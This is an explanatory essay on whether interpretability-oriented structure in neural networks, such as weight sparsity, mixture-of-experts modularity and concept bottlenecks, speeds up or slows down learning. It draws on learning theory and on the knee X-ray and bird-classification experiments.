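# Do structural priors that make models legible speed up or slow down learning?

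## Legible structure and the measures of learning speed

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Engineers choose the network's layout and training procedure, and training sets the weights. Nobody writes the resulting algorithm, and people usually can't read it off the weights. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes. Some also build networks to make this easier, by holding most weights at zero, dividing the network into parts with separate jobs, or making it predict concepts that people have named. Each of these is a structural prior, a constraint in the architecture or training that favours some solutions over others before training begins. A model is legible, or interpretable, if people can describe its internal parts correctly and use the descriptions to predict its behaviour.

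A constraint on what a network can learn may well change how fast it learns. Researchers disagree about the direction.

### A tax or a head start

People more often expect a legibility constraint to hurt learning or performance. A constraint rules out some solutions, so the best fit that satisfies it can be no better than the best fit overall. If the excluded solutions include the most efficient ones, the network needs more data or compute to do equally well. The extra data, compute or lost performance that comes with making a model legible is usually called the interpretability tax, which is negative if legibility helps. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) describes practitioners who would rather keep an accurate black box and explain its predictions afterwards. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence of the tax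 in language models. Zeroing more of the weights made the models easier to read but worse at prediction, and the paper estimates that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of comparable capability. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of legible designs, reports some drawback for every family it covers, such as weaker expressive power, extra supervision or harder optimisation.

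Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has long disputed that models must sacrifice accuracy to be legible. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls this necessary trade-off a myth and criticizes a well-known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which accuracy falls as explainability rises. The chart has no units on its axes and no data behind it. Rudin also gives counterexamples. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 inputs, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts about as well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains by reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them.

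Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, add a reason why a model might be legible without losing accuracy. On many problems, many quite different models come close to the lowest achievable error, and the larger that set is, the more likely it is to include a legible one. They even write that "interpretability often begets accuracy", but concede that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy somewhat, especially in very small models. Their case is strongest for tables of meaningful columns, such as a patient's age and number of past strokes, where even logistic regression is hard to beat. Neural networks have an advantage on images, sound and text.

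The New York example also works through people: analysts repaired the data because they understood the model. This could be true even if the network itself learns no faster from unchanged data. A separate argument, about the learner alone, is that a constraint matching the structure of the task rules out wrong solutions that the learner would otherwise need data to eliminate, so fewer examples are enough. This is compatible with the argument for a tax, since a constraint can exclude good solutions on one task and bad ones on another. The size and sign of the tax therefore have to be measured. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, dispute the tax assumption, arguing that their concept module shifts the scaling curve by a small, fixed amount.

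### Three kinds of structure

Weight sparsity means that most of the network's weights are exactly zero, so each neuron (a unit that combines its inputs into one number) connects to only a few others. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. One of their models has to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Near the input, one neuron responds to any opening quote, and a second is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to locate the opening quote and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Activation sparsity means that few of the network's units are active on any one input, regardless of how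 many weights are zero.

Modularity means that the network consists of parts that do separable jobs and exchange little information. The common version in language models is the mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a router scores N sub-networks, called experts, and runs only the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is the weighted sum y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and the weight gᵢ is zero for every expert the router doesn't choose. The share of experts in use is the activation ratio. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes an expert that specialises in closing brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, and almost none of its weights are zero. An MoE model is sparse in its activations because it runs only some of its experts, but nearly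 all the weights inside each expert are nonzero. Engineers mostly adopt the design to save compute, so any legibility is a by-product, and splitting a network into experts does not guarantee that their jobs are separable.

Concept supervision trains a model to predict concepts that people have named. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes models in which one function, g, predicts the concepts from the input x and another, f, predicts the answer from those concepts alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). The paper's knee model predicts ten clinical ratings from an X-ray, such as joint-space narrowing and bone spurs, and uses them to grade the severity of arthritis. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that rating, and the grade changes. The paper's bird model identifies 200 species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour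 and beak shape. In joint training, the network minimises its error on the answer plus λ times its error on the concepts. When λ is zero, the concept labels have no effect and the model trains as an ordinary network.

### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

In an ordinary language model, a single neuron is often polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features (properties of the input, such as "mentions a dog") than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained one to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and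 dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two in overlapping directions.

For example, a network can store two features in one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is zero or positive. Then h is positive when only f₁ is active and negative when only f₂ is active. A ReLU, which passes positive numbers and blocks negative ones, therefore reads f₁ correctly from h and f₂ correctly from −h. The reading is wrong only when both are active, which happens on one input in 10,000 if each is independently active on 1% of inputs. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show for this case that, as the features become rarer, a ReLU reader recovers nearly all of their variance, while a purely linear reader never recovers more than half. The drawback is interference, the error that one feature causes in the reading of another.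 The network is also harder for a person to inspect, since any one neuron may now carry a mixture of features.

Superposition, in which a network's features overlap, is the most concrete mechanism behind the tax view. Without overlap, a network must either drop some features or grow wider to keep them all. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network in superposition amounts to a noisy simulation of a much larger sparse network, which is the one a reader would like to have. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), stronger superposition at equal width meant lower loss (prediction error).

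How far this applies to large models is less certain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. If feature directions are all at right angles to each other but rotated away from the neuron axes, every neuron responds to several features even though no two features overlap. This kind of mixing doesn't let the model represent more features, so undoing it need not have a downside.

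A constraint can also fail to make a model legible. Barez and colleagues describe this problem with softmax linear units, an activation function that makes neurons compete so that one dominates. More neurons came to represent a single concept each, but the suppressed neurons still carried many features at low strength, and a later normalisation step could amplify them again.

### Structure built in and tools added afterwards

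Much interpretability research studies finished models without changing how they are trained. Its best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's activations. It approximates an activation vector h as Dz, a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary D, so most entries of z are zero. Training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many directions at once. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic.

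Gao, Meng and colleagues offer a usable test for telling built-in structure from added tools. Structure is built in if the legible part lies on the path of the computation, so that changing it directly changes the output. A predicted bone spur passes this test, and so does an expert. A sparse autoencoder fails because one can delete it and the model runs exactly as before. Gao, Meng and colleagues count hybrids as built-in designs that give up some fidelity. One example is a concept model with a side channel that carries information around the concepts to protect performance.

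Rudin objects to after-the-fact explanations on principle, arguing that an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it, so any other explanation is wrong somewhere. After-the-fact tools such as sparse autoencoders also cannot have changed how quickly a model learned, because researchers fit them once training is over, although fitting one for every layer takes a good deal of compute. Evidence about learning speed therefore has to come from structure that was present during training.

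### Four meanings of "faster"

Suppose two networks reach the same error on text that neither saw in training. One may have used fewer distinct examples, fewer training tokens, less compute, or less human labelling than the other. A network that used less of one of these may not have used less of the rest.

When a developer repeats data, the number of training tokens grows but the number of distinct examples does not. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) writes the total number of training tokens as D = U × E, with U unique tokens and E passes over them (epochs), so four passes over 10 billion tokens make 40 billion. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites an earlier finding that up to four passes work almost as well as fresh text, after which the gains fade quickly. According to *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), loss on a fixed pool of text stops improving at some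 finite amount of compute, after which a larger model or more passes make it worse. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that two datasets of the same length can differ in redundancy, quality and relevance, so even datasets with equal numbers of unique tokens may not be equivalent. A comparison of two designs is therefore much cleaner when both train on the same corpus.

Compute is the amount of arithmetic done in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). For a dense language model, it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training. For a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, N counts only the active parameters, those used for a given token. A design is sample-efficient if it reaches a given performance with few distinct examples or tokens, and compute-efficient if it does so with little arithmetic.

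If a method needs 20% fewer tokens than a baseline, with no tokens repeated, but uses 30% more compute per token, its total compute is 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times the baseline's. It is more sample-efficient but less compute-efficient, so it can correctly be called "20% faster" when measured in tokens and "4% slower" when measured in compute. The two methods would use equal compute if the increase per token were 25%, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

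This method's usefulness depends on which resource a developer lacks. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) divides training into compute-bound, data-bound and model-bound regimes. The method uses 4% more compute but needs a fifth less text, which is a good trade for a developer who has run out of good text but not for one with text to spare. In experiments with models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, the paper also found that compute becomes a poorer substitute for fresh data as models grow. If that continues at larger sizes, sample efficiency will become more valuable with scale.

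Measures of learning speed can easily omit human labelling. A concept bottleneck needs concept labels for its training data, though not at test time. The knee model trains on ten ratings per X-ray as well as the grade, so even if it needed half as many X-rays, it would use 0.5 × 11 = 5.5 times as many labels as a network trained on grades alone. This is a bigger problem in some cases than in others. Radiologists use those ratings to arrive at the grade, so the knee labels already existed. The bird attributes were so noisy that Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the majority value. Madsen and colleagues use an automatic annotator, which replaces most of the human labour with compute.

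All four measures also depend on the performance level chosen for the comparison. A structure may help a network learn when data are scarce but slow it down when data are plentiful, in which case a claim about learning speed is true at one error level and false at another.

### What a matched comparison holds fixed

Experimenters make two models comparable by setting some quantity equal, and each choice leaves other quantities loose.

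| Matched on | Same for both models | Free to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training examples (and passes, if the experimenters fix those too) | Compute, model size |
| Compute | Total training FLOPs | Tokens, model size |
| Active parameters | Arithmetic per token, roughly | Total parameters, and so memory and storage capacity |
| Total parameters | Memory for the weights | Arithmetic per token |
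| Loss | Predictive performance | Every cost of getting there |

A paper may use more than one measure of learning speed. Madsen and colleagues train models of several sizes at each of several fixed compute budgets (an IsoFLOP comparison), with and without the concept module, which isolates the module's effect fairly well. They also compare their 8-billion-parameter model with released models of similar size that had 2 to 16 times more training compute. Those models also differ in data and training recipe, so a gap in either direction has several possible causes.

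When comparing an MoE model with a dense one, it matters a lot whether they are matched on active or total parameters. An MoE model with the same number of active parameters as a dense model has several times as many in total, and if its neurons look cleaner, the spare capacity might be the reason. Herbst and colleagues match on active parameters for most of their comparisons, then check for this by comparing OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, with the dense OLMo-7B from the same model family. These two have about the same total, but the dense model has seven times the active parameters. Neither kind of matching controls for how long the models trained.

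Gao and colleagues compare the circuits of sparse and dense models with matched pretraining loss. This is the right way to measure how much legibility sparsity adds at equal performance, but it cannot show how much training each model needed to reach that performance.

### Scores for legibility

Any such comparison also needs a measure of legibility, and several are in use. Gao and colleagues measure circuit size. For each of 20 small Python tasks they wrote, they search for the smallest set of nodes that can still solve the task to a target loss when every other node is frozen at its average value. The score is the typical number of connections among the remaining nodes. They call circuit size "only a proxy" and spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits to check that a person could follow them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026)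 measures the share of individual weights that have their own explanation, and finds that it is large in weight-sparse models but not in dense ones.

Herbst and colleagues use single-neuron probes. For a given concept, they find the neuron whose average activation differs most between tokens with and without the concept, then train a simple classifier on that neuron alone. If the classifier does well, one can read the concept from that neuron. The neuron might still respond to other things outside the test sample, and the model might not use the neuron's information about the concept.

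The natural score for a concept bottleneck is concept accuracy, which is how often the predicted concepts match the human labels. Koh and colleagues note that a model relying on accidental correlations can score well if the validation data contain the same correlations.

Ratings are the remaining option. People can judge whether a description fits a component, or a language model can write the description and a second model can test it on new examples, as in the expert labels of Herbst and colleagues. Automatic scores of this kind need care because Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

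Legibility is about whether people can predict what a model will do, and none of these numbers measures that directly. Barez and colleagues propose measuring it as the rate at which people predict a model's behaviour correctly with an explanation minus the rate without one. Such studies are expensive, but an informal version is sometimes possible. Gao and colleagues worked out that one of their models tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. They therefore predicted that a long enough list would dilute the signal and make the model close the wrong number of brackets. It did, and the same kind of input also caused errors in dense models of similar capability.

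## What learning theory predicts

Learning theory describes how many examples or training steps a method needs under stated assumptions. It precisely defines the head start a structural prior can provide and shows where that advantage ends. Most of its results are for models far simpler than language models, often linear ones, so they are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size.

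### Finding a few relevant inputs

Suppose a label depends on only s of d inputs, and nobody knows which ones. With s = 20 and d = 10,000, there are about 2²⁰⁵ ways to choose the relevant set. A yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit, so even a perfect learner needs about 205 labels to identify the set. In general, the number of labels needed is s log d up to a constant factor, and here 20 × ln(10,000) ≈ 184. A learner that doesn't use the sparsity can need on the order of d examples, or 10,000.

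*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) shows that a small change to a standard method can decide which of these rates applies. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. To keep it from fitting noise, people usually add a penalty on large weights. An L1 penalty is based on the sum of the weights' absolute values, and an L2 penalty on the sum of their squares. With L1, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of d, multiplied by a polynomial in s and in the accuracy required. This guarantee is looser than s log d but depends on d in the same way. With L2, the number can grow in proportion to d.

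The penalties differ in how they respond to rotation. The weights (1, 0) use one input and ignore the other. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which uses both. The squares add up to 1 in either case, so an L2 penalty is the same for both solutions. The absolute values add up to 1 before the rotation and 1.41 after it, so an L1 penalty is lower for the single-input solution. A learner unaffected by rotation does not favour solutions that use few inputs. It has to find a direction in d-dimensional space, which takes about d numbers to specify. Ng proved that every such learner needs on the order of d/ε examples to get its error down to ε on some very easy problem, where the label is 1 when a single input exceeds a threshold. A good method for selecting inputs needs about log d examples.

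Ng also compared the penalties on 100 training examples, with one relevant input and up to 1,000 inputs in total. As Ng added irrelevant inputs, the error with L1 hardly changed, while the error with L2 quickly approached 50%, the error rate of guessing. L1 also did better when three inputs were relevant, and when every input mattered but each had half the weight of the one before.

Ng's list of rotation-indifferent learners includes multilayer neural networks trained by backpropagation from suitably random starting weights, so the lower bound applies to ordinary dense networks. This doesn't imply that weight-sparse language models should learn faster, because the bound is for the worst case and concerns sparsity in the raw inputs. A language model has to build its features during training, and the theorem doesn't cover sparse connections between features that don't exist yet. The guarantee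 for sparse learners also depends on the task being sparse. If 2,000 of the 10,000 inputs mattered, s log d would be about 18,400, which is more than d, and the guarantee would be worthless.

### Enough data but too much searching

Fitting logistic regression with an L1 penalty is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a false optimum. Other sparse problems can take an enormous amount of computation to solve, even when a small dataset contains enough information to determine the answer. The standard example is sparse parity, where each input is a string of d values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the values at s secret positions. With d = 50 and s = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions, so about 15 examples contain enough information to identify the right one.

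A learner that has found two of the three secret positions but has the third wrong will see zero correlation between its predictions and the labels, the same as if all three were wrong. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains how this limits gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A method that can only obtain noisy averages over the data needs on the order of dˢ of them, or 125,000 in this example. Gradient descent with noisy gradients is a method of this kind, and the limit applies to any architecture, including sparse networks.

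In experiments by Barak and colleagues, many types of network learned small parities, with up to 30 positions and four secret ones, within 100,000 steps. Typically the error stayed near chance for most of training and then dropped suddenly. No run succeeded unusually early, as some would have if the networks were just guessing until they got lucky, and the theoretical analysis shows that gradient descent gradually strengthens the correct positions while the error is still flat. The networks found sparse solutions at roughly the speed that the theory allows, even though none had a built-in preference for them.

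Parity is an extreme case, and its difficulty depends on the method. Without noise in the labels, a computer can find the secret set quickly by solving a system of linear equations. With noise, the best known algorithm takes time nearly exponential in d when the secret set grows in proportion to d, according to *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026). Gradient training may also need more data than the information count suggests. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that sparse parity takes on the order of d^(s/2) examples, about 350 here compared with 15 in principle, and adds that larger models can often learn from fewer. If so, a developer can sometimes reduce the number of examples needed by making the model larger, which is the opposite of removing weights.

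### Modular networks on modular tasks

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, study how the number of examples grows with a task's dimension m, the number of independent ways in which its input can vary. They begin by replacing the network with a linear model. The target is a weighted sum of infinitely many random features of the input, and the typical size of the weights declines along the list. The model controls only the first p weights. Training fits these to n examples, choosing the smallest weights if several settings fit equally well. When n exceeds p by at least two and there is one output, their formula for the expected test error simplifies to

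T × (1 + p / (n − p − 1)).

Here T is the variance of the part of the target that lies outside the model's p features, so more data cannot remove it. The bracket is the penalty for estimating p weights from a limited sample, and it approaches 1 as n grows.

The dimension m enters through T. To describe an arbitrary function, a model needs enough free parameters to set the function's value everywhere in the input space. A grid with ten points along each axis has 100 points in two dimensions and a billion in nine. Boopathy and colleagues take this exponential growth from earlier work on regression and build it into the sizes of the target's weights, so that the effective number of free parameters is Ω²ᵐ for some constant Ω. They estimate Ω at 1.57 from networks trained on a task made of sine waves. The effective number is then about 90 for m = 5 and 8,300 for m = 10, and the number of examples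 needed grows similarly. With p = 1,000, the model cannot represent about 6% of the target's variance at m = 2 and 89% at m = 9.

These figures are for a monolithic network, which has no modules. The modular network is a sum of smaller networks, each of which receives only a b-dimensional linear projection of the input, with b much smaller than m. If the task is also a sum of functions of b-dimensional projections, each module has to learn a function of b variables, and b replaces m in the formula for T. With b = 1 and p = 1,000, about 1% of the variance of the functions that the modules have to learn is out of reach, however large m is.

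Boopathy and colleagues conclude that the number of examples a modular network needs does not depend on the task's dimension, m. This is slightly too strong. The network has to learn m × b numbers for each projection. Their proof assumes that the network has more than mb parameters, and the dimension-free formula applies only when there are more examples than parameters, so the number of examples still has to grow at least in proportion to m. Replacing exponential growth with linear growth would still greatly reduce the number of examples needed.

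The saving depends on each module having a low-dimensional input, the model's output being the sum of the modules' outputs, and the task having the same form. An MoE language model roughly meets the second condition but normally not the first, because each expert receives a token's full internal representation. Boopathy and colleagues expect routing to bring similar benefits only to the extent that it lets modules work on low-dimensional inputs.

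The linear analysis also assumes that training finds the best solution. In a real network, gradient descent has to find the projections and learn the modules' functions at the same time, and it can fail at this, as it can with parity. Boopathy and colleagues stress that a modular architecture does not find the right modules by itself, citing earlier experiments in which modules failed to specialise. They therefore adjust the projections before training the whole network as usual. For any choice of projections, one can calculate the smallest weights that fit the training data. The adjustment minimises the size of these weights, because wrong projections should make the data harder to fit and so require larger ones.

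Their first test uses the sine-wave task, in which the target is a sum of m functions, each varying along one direction of an m-dimensional input. They measured how many examples networks needed to reach a test loss of 1.5, for m from 2 to 9. Modular networks with the extra step needed the fewest. Modular networks that started from random projections did worse than monolithic ones, although their architecture matched the task exactly. Even with the extra step, the number of examples needed depended on the dimension, which the theory predicts it should not. Boopathy and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimisation. The threshold may also be lenient, because a network that always output zero would average a loss of 1.5 if each function contained three sine waves, as in the paper's illustration.

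On a nonlinear version of the task with five dimensions and 1,000 examples, random modular networks did beat monolithic ones, with a test loss of 0.56 against 1.30, and the extra step reduced it further to 0.39. In the third task, Compositional CIFAR-10, the network receives several small photographs as one input and must classify each one. With six photographs, in combinations of classes that never occurred in training, the monolithic network classified 42.6% of them correctly, the random modular network 45.3%, and the modular network with the extra step 49.9%. Chance is 10%. All the modules in this task shared one set of weights, which builds in another correct assumption, that every photograph needs the same kind of classification. This sharing may explain some of the modular networks' lead over the monolithic one.

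### What concept labels add

Concept labels, unlike sparsity and modularity, bring new information into training. In 2009 Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist described this general setting as learning using privileged information. Each training example has an input, an answer and an extra description, such as a biopsy image, a diagnosis and a pathologist's written notes. The notes are missing when the model is in use, so they can only help by leading the learner to a better rule for predicting the diagnosis from the image. A concept bottleneck also makes the model predict the extra description and base its answer on that prediction.

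*CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) calculates how much extra labels help in chain-of-thought training, where each example includes the intermediate steps that lead to the answer. A learner that sees only answers needs on the order of V/ε examples to reach an error of ε, where V measures the size of the set of rules it has to choose from. The number grows as ε shrinks because a rule that gives the wrong answer on 1% of inputs is contradicted by only about one example in 100. But if that rule's intermediate steps are wrong on half of all inputs, a learner that sees the steps will detect the error after about two examples.

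Altabaa and colleagues measure this by the quantity I = −ln(q), where q is the probability that the hardest wrong rule to catch matches the correct one in both its answer and its steps. The number of examples needed is on the order of V/I. If q is 0.5, I is 0.69, and the number needed drops from 100V to about 1.4V. If the steps never reveal a mistake that the answer doesn't, I is close to ε and the labels don't reduce the number of examples needed. Concept labels are therefore useful when they separate rules whose answers rarely differ. The formula leaves out the cost of labelling the steps.

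Because intermediate labels reward partial progress, they can also shorten a search, which a sparsity constraint could not do for parity. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) describes how to break a parity into a tree of two-way products. With 50 positions and four secret ones, there are 230,300 possible sets. A label for the product of the first two secret positions lets the learner search for that pair alone, among 1,225 possibilities, and a second label does the same for the other pair. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) proves that step labels exponentially reduce the number of examples needed by a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that without these labels, the network can still be unable to predict the parity after a reasonable number of gradient steps.

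### The error of a concept bottleneck

In a bottleneck, the concepts also restrict how the model can compute its answer. Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, work out the effect on error for linear networks. They use Bayesian learning, which averages over all weight settings in proportion to how well they explain the data. For large n the expected error is about a/n, where a is a constant that depends on the model. For a bottleneck,

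a = (inputs + outputs) × concepts / 2,

which is half the number of weights. With 10 inputs, five concepts and one output, a is 27.5. For an ordinary linear network of the same shape, a formula that they quote gives a = 5. Many different weight settings in the ordinary network compute the same function, and the data don't need to distinguish between them. In the bottleneck the concept labels determine every weight.

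The bottleneck's error includes its errors on the concepts, which 50 of its 55 weights are there to predict, while the ordinary network's error covers only the answer. The more than fivefold difference therefore shows that the bottleneck has more to learn, but leaves open whether interpretability makes its answers worse.

Hayashi and Sawada (2024), in *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)*, extend the analysis to a partial bottleneck, in which some of the middle units have concept labels and the rest are unconstrained. They prove that the partial model's a is never higher than the full model's. In the same example, with three labelled concepts and two unconstrained units, a is at most 21.5. The paper's title states that the partial model "outperforms" the full one, but the comparison has a similar weakness, because the partial model has only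 three concepts to predict instead of five.

Both analyses assume that the model can represent the true relationship exactly, so the error shrinks to zero as data accumulate. An incomplete list of concepts breaks this assumption. Suppose a bird classifier has concepts for wing colour and beak shape but none for leg colour, and two species that each make up 10% of the photographs differ only in leg colour. Even a model that predicts every listed concept perfectly cannot distinguish these species, so it misclassifies at least half of their photographs. Its overall error cannot fall below 10%, however many photographs it trains on.

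Free units remove this floor because the network can use one of them to represent leg colour, but that unit has no label, so a person would have to work out what it means. The network might also remove the floor less visibly. If its concept scores can take any value between 0 and 1, joint training may teach it to encode leg colour in small variations of the score for wing colour. This would improve the network's answers but mislead anyone who assumes that the score describes only wing colour.

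### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Without concept labels, a network can learn the wrong concepts even when the developer fixes the rule that connects concepts to answers, because wrong concepts can also produce correct answers under that rule. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that must stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is in the road, and that trains only on the correct decisions. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light gets every decision right. If someone then reuses its concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will also fail to stop for pedestrians.

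Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, a solution that fits the training answers as well as possible but uses concepts that differ from the intended ones. They also give a way to count the shortcuts, which we can apply to a simplified version of the car with four situations: a clear road, a red light, a pedestrian, and a red light with a pedestrian. The rule gives "stop" for the last three, so the network can confuse them and still make the right decision. It can give each of the three any of three descriptions, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to decide perfectly, only one of which has the right concepts.

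More data of the same kind doesn't help, since all 27 solutions already give the right answer in every situation. In experiments, Marconato and colleagues found shortcuts even with large, unbiased datasets. Additional tasks do help, because they rule out some of the solutions. If the network also has to make the ambulance's decisions, it can no longer confuse a red light with a pedestrian, and only four of the 27 solutions remain. Adding labels for the red light then leaves only the correct one. The number of shortcuts also depends on which situations the data contain, on the training objective and on the architecture of the part that extracts the concepts.

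A rule of this kind may still reduce the number of examples needed to get the answers right, because it excludes every network that breaks the rule. A structural prior can therefore speed up learning without making the model legible.

### When a prior stops paying

How much a constraint helps depends on the amount of data. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) applies a standard bound to concept bottlenecks. Under this bound, test error is at most training error plus a term of order √(C/n), where C measures the complexity of the set of functions the model can express and n is the number of training examples. A constraint can lower C, but the benefit shrinks as n grows. If the constraint also excludes the best functions, it raises training error, and more data won't undo that increase.

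Suppose, using invented error rates, that the bird classifier has an error of 20/n as an ordinary network and 2/n as a bottleneck with a complete concept list. Leaving leg colour off the list adds the 10% floor to the bottleneck's error.

| Training examples | Ordinary network | Complete concept list | Leg colour missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 4% | 14% |
| 180 | 11.1% | 1.1% | 11.1% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
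| 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.002% | 10% |

The complete list is a true prior. Its advantage in error falls from 36 percentage points at 50 examples to less than 0.02 at 100,000, but it still needs only a tenth as many examples as the ordinary network to reach any error rate. Whether a true prior is worth having on a large dataset therefore depends on whether a developer cares about a small difference in error or about the amount of data needed to reach a given error rate.

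The incomplete list is a false prior. The bottleneck that uses it performs better than the ordinary network with up to 180 examples and worse with more. An experiment with 50 examples would show both bottlenecks learning much faster than the ordinary network, but it wouldn't show that one of them would soon stop improving.

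## Small-data experiments with concept labels

Most work on concept bottlenecks builds on the knee and bird models of Koh and colleagues, who also tested sample efficiency directly. Concept labels greatly reduced the amount of data needed to train the knee models, but made little difference for the bird models.

### Knees and birds

The knee models were trained on 21,340 X-rays from 2,456 people, with each X-ray graded from 0 to 3 for severity. The bird models were trained on about 4,800 photographs, or 24 per species. Both started from networks already trained to recognise everyday objects.

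Koh and colleagues trained their bottlenecks in three ways. In independent training, the first part of the model learns to predict the concepts from the images, and the second part learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels, so the second part receives no incorrect concepts as input until the test. In sequential training, the second part learns from the first part's predictions instead, so it can adjust to their errors. In joint training, errors on the answer can also change what the concept units represent.

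The standard model has the same layers but trains on the answers alone. The other two baselines are a standard model without the narrow layer where the concepts would go, and a multi-task model that learns to predict both the concepts and the answer without basing the answer on the concepts.

| Model | Knees: root-mean-square error in grade | Birds: share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
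| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Standard, no narrow layer | 0.443 | 17.3% |
| Multi-task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

To measure sample efficiency, Koh and colleagues also retrained the models on random subsets of the training data. On the knee data, a sequential bottleneck trained on about 25% of the data did as well as the standard model trained on all of it. On the bird data, the standard and joint models were the most accurate at every size, and the joint model was slightly more accurate than the standard one only when there were few photographs. The researchers chose the training settings on the full datasets and reused them for the subsets, so the results may understate the accuracy of any model that needs different settings when there is less data.

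### Why the knees gained more

A four-level grade supplies at most two bits of information and doesn't indicate which part of the X-ray matters. The ten ratings do, because each concerns one feature in one place, such as bone spurs on the inner side of the thigh bone. Two knees with the same grade can also have different ratings, so the ratings add information that the grade lacks. Since radiologists use these features to decide the grade, a network that predicts them well has most of the information it needs to predict the grade.

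The bird attributes add much less information. Every photograph of a species has the same 112 labels, so anyone who knows the species already knows the attributes. The labels can be wrong for a particular photograph, such as when the bird's tail is out of sight. They do add a table of which species share which features. Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, found that a logistic regression given the true attributes identified the species every time, so on this dataset the attributes are close to a second encoding of the species label.

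That table can still help when backgrounds change between training and test. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared against one kind of background in training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard model misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, and the joint bottleneck misclassified 48.2%. Several species have black wings, so black wings appear against several backgrounds in training, and a network can't rely on the background to predict them.

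The choice of concepts also mattered for the knee X-rays. The original data had eight more ratings, for features absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays. Koh and colleagues left these out because including them made the predicted grades worse. The fourfold saving was therefore measured with a selected list of concepts that experts already used for the task.

### The labels or the bottleneck

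The baselines partly separate the effect of the extra labels from the effect of forcing the answer to go through them. Removing the narrow layer from the standard model changed almost nothing, so narrowness alone explains neither the gain on the knees nor the loss on the birds. The multi-task model, which is trained on the extra labels but doesn't have to base its answer on them, achieved about 70% of the sequential bottleneck's improvement on the knees (0.016 of 0.023). The remaining difference is within the variation between training runs. On the birds, the multi-task model had the lowest error of any model, while the joint bottleneck did worse than the standard model.

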